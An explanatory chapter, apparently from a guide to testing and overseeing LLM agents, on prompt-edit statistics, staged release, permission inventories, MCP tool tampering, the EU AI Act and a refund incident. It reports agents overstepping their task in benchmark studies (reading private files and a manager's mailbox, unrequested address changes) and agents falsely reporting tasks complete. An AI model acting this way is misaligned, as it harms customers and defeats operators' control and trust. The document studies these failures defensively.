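An agent's tool calls are often easier to check than its answers. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for events in Munich in English, Chinese or German. A program can confirm that the agent called the right tool with the right city without judging answers in three languages.

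Rabanser and colleagues summarise such differences in two numbers. One compares how often each type of action occurs. The other is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into another, divided by the length of the longer sequence. In repeated runs, agents chose similar actions but often in a different order.

These numbers are useful for finding runs to read, but they don't measure harm. Suppose the shop's agent normally looks up the customer, reads the carrier's page, issues a refund and sends an email. If the new version skips the carrier's page, one of four actions is missing and the distance is 0.25. If it only swaps the first two actions, the distance is 0.5, although nothing is wrong.

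The engineer runs both versions on 1,140 past conversations, 400 of them about late parcels. A program compares each refund with the refund policy, and a staff member reviews the doubtful ones.

| | Current prompt | With the new line |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of reply | 140 words | 78 words |
| Carrier's page read, in 400 late-parcel cases | 392 (98%) | 340 (85%) |
| Refunds | 342 | 367 |
| Wrong refunds | 23 (2.0%) | 47 (4.1%) |
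| Address changes nobody asked for | 0 | 9 |

The replies are as short and friendly as the head of support wanted, and a reviewer who read only the replies would probably have approved the edit. But to finish in one message, the agent sometimes refunded a parcel without checking where it was. In nine conversations, it changed the delivery address because the customer had mentioned staying somewhere else. If both versions were equally likely to do that, all nine cases would come from the same version in only about 1 in 256 tests.

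### How many runs a comparison needs

The engineer chose 1,140 conversations because that is roughly the number needed to notice a doubling of wrong refunds from 2% to 4%. For an old rate *p*₁ and a new rate *p*₂, the number of runs per version is approximately:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rate hasn't changed, counting apparent falls as well as rises, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. With 1,140 runs of each version, the shop would expect about 23 wrong refunds from the old version and 46 from the new one. With 100 runs of each, it would expect two and four, a difference that chance alone often produces.

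| Change to detect | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| From 2% to 10% | About 135 |
| From 2% to 4% | About 1,140 |
| From 2% to 3% | About 3,820 |
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 |

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Running 57 cases 20 times each also gives 1,140 runs, but mostly provides information about those 57 cases, so a single unusual case can decide the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison without repeated runs in which one setup led by 0.054 on a group of tasks, helped by an advantage of 0.300 on a single task.

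An agent's score can change from run to run without any edit. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 agent setups ten times each on 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each setup's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose the most likely next token, didn't remove the variation. At the typical level of variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine passes through all 500 tasks for each version.

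### What clean tests establish about rare actions

For the worst actions, the hope is to see none at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean result leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred test runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At the shop's 300 conversations a day, that still allows up to three failures a day. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations would occur about once a month, and ruling out that rate with the same confidence takes roughly 30,000 clean runs.

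Even that many runs would cover only the kinds of conversation in the test set, and an attacker can look for others. For a rare and severe action, removing the ability is much better than gathering evidence that the agent seldom uses it. The payment provider's $200 limit applies to every refund regardless of the prompt, and a few attempts to exceed it are enough to check that it works. Prompt tests are best for the frequent, moderately harmful mistakes that such limits still allow.

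### A tested line that harmed Claude Code

In April 2026, a limit on the length of replies made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, perform worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April) explains that the company was preparing the product for Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot. It added a line to the system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final replies to 100 words unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the line with the new model on 16 April.

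Anthropic was already investigating complaints about two earlier changes. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning in March, and a bug later kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Because the changes affected different users at different times, the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and the company's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. Engineers then removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each one with a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

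The post doesn't report how often Anthropic repeated that test or whether 3% means percentage points. A single run could show a drop of this size by chance, and running a larger set of tests makes it more likely that at least one will. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. Removing one line is also easy, so Anthropic had good reason to act before it was certain.

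The original tests probably covered too few kinds of task. If so, repeating them more often would have made the results for those tasks more precise without showing how the change affected other tasks. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to use trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality.

Testing each model separately is sensible because a prompt that suits one may not suit the next. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that the company later removed most of the text for its Fable 5 models, which it found worked better with fewer instructions and examples. A model update therefore needs the same tests as a prompt edit.

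### Releasing in stages

The shop's engineer rewrites the proposed line as "Keep the final reply short and friendly" and runs the tests again. This time there are 25 wrong refunds and no unrequested address changes. The new prompt could still be less safe than the old one, because the result is consistent with a wrong-refund rate anywhere from 1 percentage point lower to about 1.4 points higher than the old prompt's. The engineer also tries the line on conversations from a different month, because a prompt rewritten until it passes one set of cases may only work on those cases.

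The new version then goes to 10% of customers for a week, while the other 90% stay on the old one. The harness assigns versions by customer so that nobody's treatment changes halfway through a case. The shop compares the two groups over the same days because a comparison with the previous week would mix the effect of the prompt with that of any holiday or courier strike.

At 300 conversations a day, the trial covers about 210. At the old rate, about four would end in a wrong refund. The engineer decides in advance to roll back at the tenth wrong refund. If the rate hasn't changed, this rule causes a needless rollback only about 1% of the time. The rule is almost certain to catch a rise to 10%, but it would catch a doubling to 4% only about a third of the time. Detecting a doubling with 80% probability would take about 800 conversations on the new version, or almost four weeks. The trial is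 mainly useful for finding large problems and situations that the test cases didn't include.

Some events, such as an address change nobody asked for, should end the trial the first time they occur. The staff member on duty needs the authority and a simple way to switch back to the previous prompt without waiting for the engineer. Afterwards, someone has to use the release numbers in the log to find the affected customers.

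A 10% trial exposes fewer customers to ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the worst case in proportion, because an attacker can open new accounts until one gets the new version. The engineer therefore gives the trial its own refund key with a limit of three refunds an hour and lowers the limit on the main key to 27. The trial can then lose at most $2,400 in four hours, and the maximum loss for both versions together stays at $24,000.

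### Matching the effort to the writes

Testing every edit this thoroughly can be expensive. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios and complex runs costing $5 to $15 each, a single check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The 100 runs are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80% if the old version's success rate is already known exactly. A team that has to measure both versions needs about 200 runs of each.

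Simpler agents cost far less. Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents per run. At that price, the shop's comparison of 2,280 runs costs about $70. A doubling of wrong refunds would mean about six more a day at an average of $60 each, or about $360 a day, so catching it would recover the cost of the model calls within a day. Preparing the cases and judging the results cost the shop more than running the cases.

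A sequential test checks the evidence as it arrives and stops once the answer is clear, which can reduce the number of runs. Bhardwaj reports a 78% reduction, though he is an independent developer evaluating his own tool. The tool can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail. If an agent moves money, the old version should stay in service after an inconclusive result.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring agents to be more reliable as they become more autonomous, because nobody checks an autonomous agent's actions before they take effect. A practical rule is to base the amount of testing on the worst write the agent can make, not on the number of words in the edit. The run counts below are judgement calls.

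| Worst write the agent can make | Before release | Release |
|---|---|---|
| None, and it reads only public data | About 20 cases, read by whoever made the edit | To everyone at once |
| One that the company can undo in minutes | 100 to 200 runs per version, with tool calls compared | 10% of users for a day |
| One that nobody can undo, within an enforced limit | 1,000 or more runs per version, including past failures and attacks | 10% of users for a week, with rollback limits |
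| One that nobody can undo, with no enforced limit, or a change of permissions | Narrow the access or require approval first | Only once that is in place |

A corrected spelling mistake usually doesn't need 1,000 runs, but the person making an edit is a poor judge of which edits are harmless, as the shop's line about tone showed. An engineer can collect small edits into one weekly release and test them all with the same 1,000 runs. If the combined version fails, the engineer can remove the edits one at a time to find the cause, as Anthropic did.

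The head of support had asked for a faster route for urgent edits, one that takes no more than an hour. With 50 copies of the agent running in parallel and a minute per conversation, the 2,280 test runs take about 46 minutes, but judging the doubtful refunds takes longer. The shop therefore lets an urgent edit go live after a short test, provided a staff member approves every refund until the full results are in.

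## Keeping the inventory true after release

The shop's prompt tests rely on the tools and credentials around the prompt still matching the inventory. These matched when the engineer completed the last row, but other people have since kept changing the systems the agent uses, and most of them have never seen the inventory.

### How a correct row becomes false

A credential can gain permissions without any change to the agent. Suppose the agent's database key can change only delivery addresses. A colleague who needs to repair customer records gives the key full write access and forgets to revoke that access afterward. The key can now change the email address on an account, which the engineer had ruled out so that nobody could redirect one customer's details to another person. None of the agent's six tools offers that change, so the agent behaves as before and no test fails. A provider can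 also widen a key's access by adding operations to a permission the key already has.

The code behind a tool can change while its name, arguments and description stay the same. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for stricter tool definitions in MCP, points out that a server's operator can do this without notifying anyone. In its example, a user approves a wallpaper tool that asks only for internet access and the right to change the desktop. Weeks later, the provider or someone who has broken into its server replaces the code. *MCP-38* adds that a malicious update to a software package the server depends on can have the same effect. A fingerprint of the tool's description would not detect either kind of change.

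The public MCP registry holds no tool definitions, so it can't be used to measure how common such changes are. The closest sign visible there is a change of host. Kraishan found that 370 of the servers with several versions (4.2%) had switched hosts while keeping the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine migrations, but clients get no notice of either a migration or a takeover. Reviews also go out of date quickly. Among servers whose registry entry changed, the median first change came on the day of publication.

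Kraishan recommends that clients store each server's host and package fingerprint, and alert the user if either changes. This works well for a package that the company runs itself. A remote server can run new code at the same address, so a company that uses one should also call its tools regularly on test records and compare the effects with those of earlier calls.

Another service can make the inventory inaccurate by sharing its data with a new recipient. If the order system's owner hires a company to email customers for reviews, that company may receive every address the agent writes. Nothing changes on the agent's side, and the owner has no reason to tell the support team unless they have agreed on this beforehand.

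Finally, the agent may be given new tasks. The head of support might ask it to decide which customers can pay in instalments. It would need no new tool, since it can already read past orders, but a wrong answer could now deny someone credit.

### Events that call for a new check

| Event | What to check again | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A key gains a permission, or its provider redefines one | The key's rows and every path that uses them | Owner of the service |
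| A tool's code, packages or host change | Its destinations, and its effects on a test record | Engineer in charge of the agent |
| A service sends its data to a new recipient | Indirect services, and what remains after an undo | Owner of the service, with whoever is responsible for customer data |
| The agent gets a new task or new users | The whole inventory, the worst case and the legal position | Head of finance, with whoever is responsible for customer data |
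| The network log shows an unlisted host | What the host receives | Engineer, who blocks it until someone explains it |
| The model changes | Tool calls on the test cases | Engineer in charge of the agent |
| An incident occurs, or 90 days pass without a check | Every row, and the two measures below | Engineer in charge of the agent |

The person who wants a change shouldn't be the only one to approve it. The head of support wants the instalment decisions, for example, but the shop and its customers would bear the losses.

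People forget to report changes, so software should detect as many of them as possible. The engineer writes a nightly program that reads each key's permissions from the service that issued the key and compares them with the inventory. It would have reported the widened database key by Saturday morning. No program can detect a new recipient such as the review company this way, so the engineer asks the owner of each service about new recipients every quarter.

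### Coverage

Two simple measures help to show how far the inventory has drifted from the real system. Coverage is the share of observed destinations that the inventory lists. If *O* is the set of hosts in the network log and *L* the set of listed hosts, then:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O \cap L|}{|O|}$$

The shop's log for the past 90 days contains ten hosts, nine of which are in the inventory, so coverage is 90%. The tenth belongs to a company that checks postal addresses. A colleague had added the check to update_order after several parcels went to misspelled streets, and had put the host on the network allowlist but not in the inventory. As a result, the company had been receiving every new delivery address, and nobody had looked at what it keeps. The engineer adds a row for the host and finds an owner for it. From now on, a program builds the allowlist from the inventory, so a host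 without a row stays blocked.

The explanation of the tenth host is more useful than the percentage, because coverage would also have been 90% if that host had belonged to an attacker. Coverage counts each host once, however often the agent contacts it, and doesn't show whether the agent has started using a new operation on a listed host. It also excludes indirect services, so omitting the marketing platform from the inventory wouldn't change it. A long enough list scores 100% even if half the rows describe services that the agent stopped using a year ago.

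### Unused permission

The other measure is the share of granted operations that the agent has not used in 90 days. If *G* is the set of operations its credentials permit and *U* the set it used, then:

$$\text{unused permission} = 1 - \frac{|U|}{|G|}$$

| Service | Operations granted | Used in 90 days | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order system | 84 | 6 | 78 |
| Customer database | 41 | 5 | 36 |
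| All others | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 140 | 18 | 122 (87%) |

The engineer takes these figures from the services' audit logs because the network log lists only hosts. Most of the excess access is in the order system. The agent's key there lets it split orders, change prices and cancel whole batches, although update_order does none of this.

Some unused operations are still necessary. If the shop needs an operation twice a year on average, at random times, the chance that it is missing from a 90-day log is:

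$$e^{-2 \times 90/365} \approx 61\%$$

Deleting everything unused would therefore remove many rare but necessary permissions, and the shop would notice only when it needed them. The engineer first asks the owners, who agree to remove 112 of the 122 unused permissions and want to keep ten, including one for cancelling all open orders of a recalled product. Nannini and colleagues describe credentials that an agent receives only for the action it is about to perform. These would suit the ten remaining cases, since a recall leaves enough time for someone to grant the permission. Until the shop sets this up, the agent can perform 28 operations, ten of them unused (36%).

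The percentage gives every operation the same weight, though one unused right to send payouts is worse than 50 unused rights to read order statuses. It also counts every used operation as needed, but agents sometimes use more power than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests for this by offering agents several tools that can each complete the task, so the more powerful one is never needed. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of excess privilege in ordinary use, describes one way this happens, in which the model uses a broader tool because the narrow one lacks some optional feature. The 18 used operations are therefore worth reviewing too.

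### Agents that go beyond their task

An agent may start using a dormant permission because more access seems helpful. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this authorization drift. The agent exceeds the limits of its task while pursuing the user's goal, without an attacker telling it to. In the paper's example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the agent already has the contact details it needs. It still looks through private customer records and then a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

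Their benchmark has 648 tasks in seven fields, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. It distinguishes four ways an agent can go too far: reading too much data, using forbidden tools, widening the task, and continuing after it should have stopped. The group tested 13 models in 25,207 runs.

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% |
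| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92% | 43% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 17% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% |

The models that completed the most tasks also drifted the most, with rates from 43% to 61%. Llama-4-Maverick's low rate is not a reason to prefer it, because it did little and so had few chances to drift. The most common kind of drift was reading excess data, which mostly happened early in a run, while widening the task came later. Across all models, the rate was 40% in finance and online commerce and 50% in office work, the highest of the seven fields.

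Making the agent plan its steps before acting reduced drift in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 61% to 8%. But the share of drift-free runs that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%, so the planning mostly stopped the agent from working.

Cao and colleagues say that these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. They kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut, which removed the tasks on which agents behave well. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B made half of those trial runs, so the selection may partly explain its place at the top. A human reviewer checked 20 tasks and found a workable permitted route in only 14. However, at least one model completed 86% of the analysed tasks without drifting, so most of the overstepping was avoidable.

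Newer models do better on a different test, though the two sets of rates aren't comparable. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and setup. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

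In one run, the user asked for a sales target stored in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the running programs, searched the home directory and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps. The agent at PocketOS found its token through a similar search.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the rate of unauthorised actions was higher under ordinary, harmless pressure (23.5%) than under a malicious instruction (17.6%). An agent trained to resist injections can therefore still take unauthorised actions when nobody is attacking it.

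Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases in which an agent had already exceeded its authority, so their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect this to happen in one of them goes too far. The tasks also have a five-minute limit, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours.

Agents that asked the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not explain the difference, because the agents may have asked more often on tasks where the limits were clear. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every unauthorised proposal, which a busy person might not do.

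The shop's inventory stays true despite drift because it lists what the credentials permit, not what the agent is supposed to do. But drift makes the unused rows more dangerous than they look, so the engineer sets an alert for the first use of any operation that has been idle for 90 days. The agent can do little excess reading, the most common kind of drift, because get_customer now returns only the record of the customer who is writing to the shop.

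### Changes under the EU AI Act

For some agents, an outdated inventory may become a legal problem. The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Nannini and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. They reason that the legal duties for an agent depend on what it does and to whom, and that its internal design hardly matters.

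The shop's inventory has no column for affected people. The engineer adds one and finds that update_order can affect people who have never dealt with the shop, such as someone waiting for a gift.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" is a later change that the provider did not foresee in that assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to three kinds of change in an agent:

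| Change | Their reading |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses among documented tools or retrieves documents | Not a substantial modification, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it |
| The model keeps learning from use | May be one, if the assessment didn't cover it |
| The agent finds new ways to combine tools, or its memory gradually changes what it does | The hardest case, because no single event marks the change |

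For the hardest case, they argue that a provider that keeps no record of its agent's tools, memory and rules can't distinguish a lasting change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs. The provider then can't show that the agent is still the system it assessed, so it can't meet the Act's requirements on human oversight, accuracy, logging and monitoring after sale. They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift can't lawfully go on the EU market.

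This is the authors' interpretation. When they wrote, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents' use of tools or on changes in their behaviour at run time. The argument seems sound for an agent whose changes are untraceable, but the Act doesn't require identical behaviour in every run, and a provider can do a lot to make changes traceable. The paper recommends saving regular snapshots of the tool list, memory and rules, comparing behaviour with a baseline, and starting a new assessment when the difference exceeds a set limit. The shop's release record already does part of this.

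Their claim that this is "the current legal position" also needs correcting, because they wrote while the EU was still negotiating a delay. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. The regulation moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Providers have longer to prepare than the paper's planning date of August 2026 suggests.

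Agents that find new tools while running pose a further difficulty, because the Act expects providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers, and a provider can't sign one with the operator of a tool that the agent will discover next month. Nannini and colleagues describe the conformity assessment of such an agent as a snapshot of a tool catalogue that may already be out of date. Testing every combination isn't possible either. With *k* tools and *n* steps there are up to *k*ⁿ sequences, so even the shop's six tools allow about 60 million sequences of ten calls. A provider can avoid the problem by limiting the agent to a fixed list of tools from suppliers it has agreements with, but an agent meant to find new tools would then lose much of its value.

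The shop's agent is probably not high-risk. Instalment decisions could change that, since they involve judging whether a person is creditworthy, but the shop leaves them to its staff. For customer-service agents, the paper lists data protection law and a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

### An afternoon of wrong refunds

At 5 p.m., a finance employee notices that the agent has refunded 26 lost parcels since noon, all sent with the same carrier. The usual number is one or two. The employee opens the inventory to the row for refunds.

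The row lists the agent's own refund key and shows that no other program uses it, so the employee revokes it at once. Payments to suppliers continue, and customers who ask for a refund now reach a staff member. The employee then calls the incident contacts in the row, and the payment provider can still stop four refunds it has not yet sent. The other 22 have cost the shop about $1,300.

The engineer then works out what the agent did from the services' audit logs, not the agent's own account. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported a task as complete when the system's state contradicted them. The order system's log shows that the agent also used update_order to mark all 26 orders as lost. The inventory lists the customer database as a second system that this tool writes to, so staff restore the orders from their history and correct the database by hand before its nightly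 copy goes out. They also write to the customers, who have already received an automatic email about a lost parcel.

The release numbers in the log show that all 26 refunds came from a release that had run for three weeks with a normal number of refunds, so restoring an older prompt would probably not help. The engineer then looks at the tool results. The carrier had redesigned its tracking page that morning and put a link reading "Parcel lost?" where the delivery status used to be. The shop's tool copied those words, and the agent mistook them for the delivery status.

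If the agent had sent customer data to a stranger, the employee would also have seen from the data class in the row that there was a deadline, since EU data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the authority of a leak. Here the remaining work is technical. The engineer corrects the tool, tests it and issues a new refund key. Every hour, a program now uses each carrier's page to look up a parcel that arrived last year, and blocks refunds for that carrier's parcels if the result is anything but "delivered".
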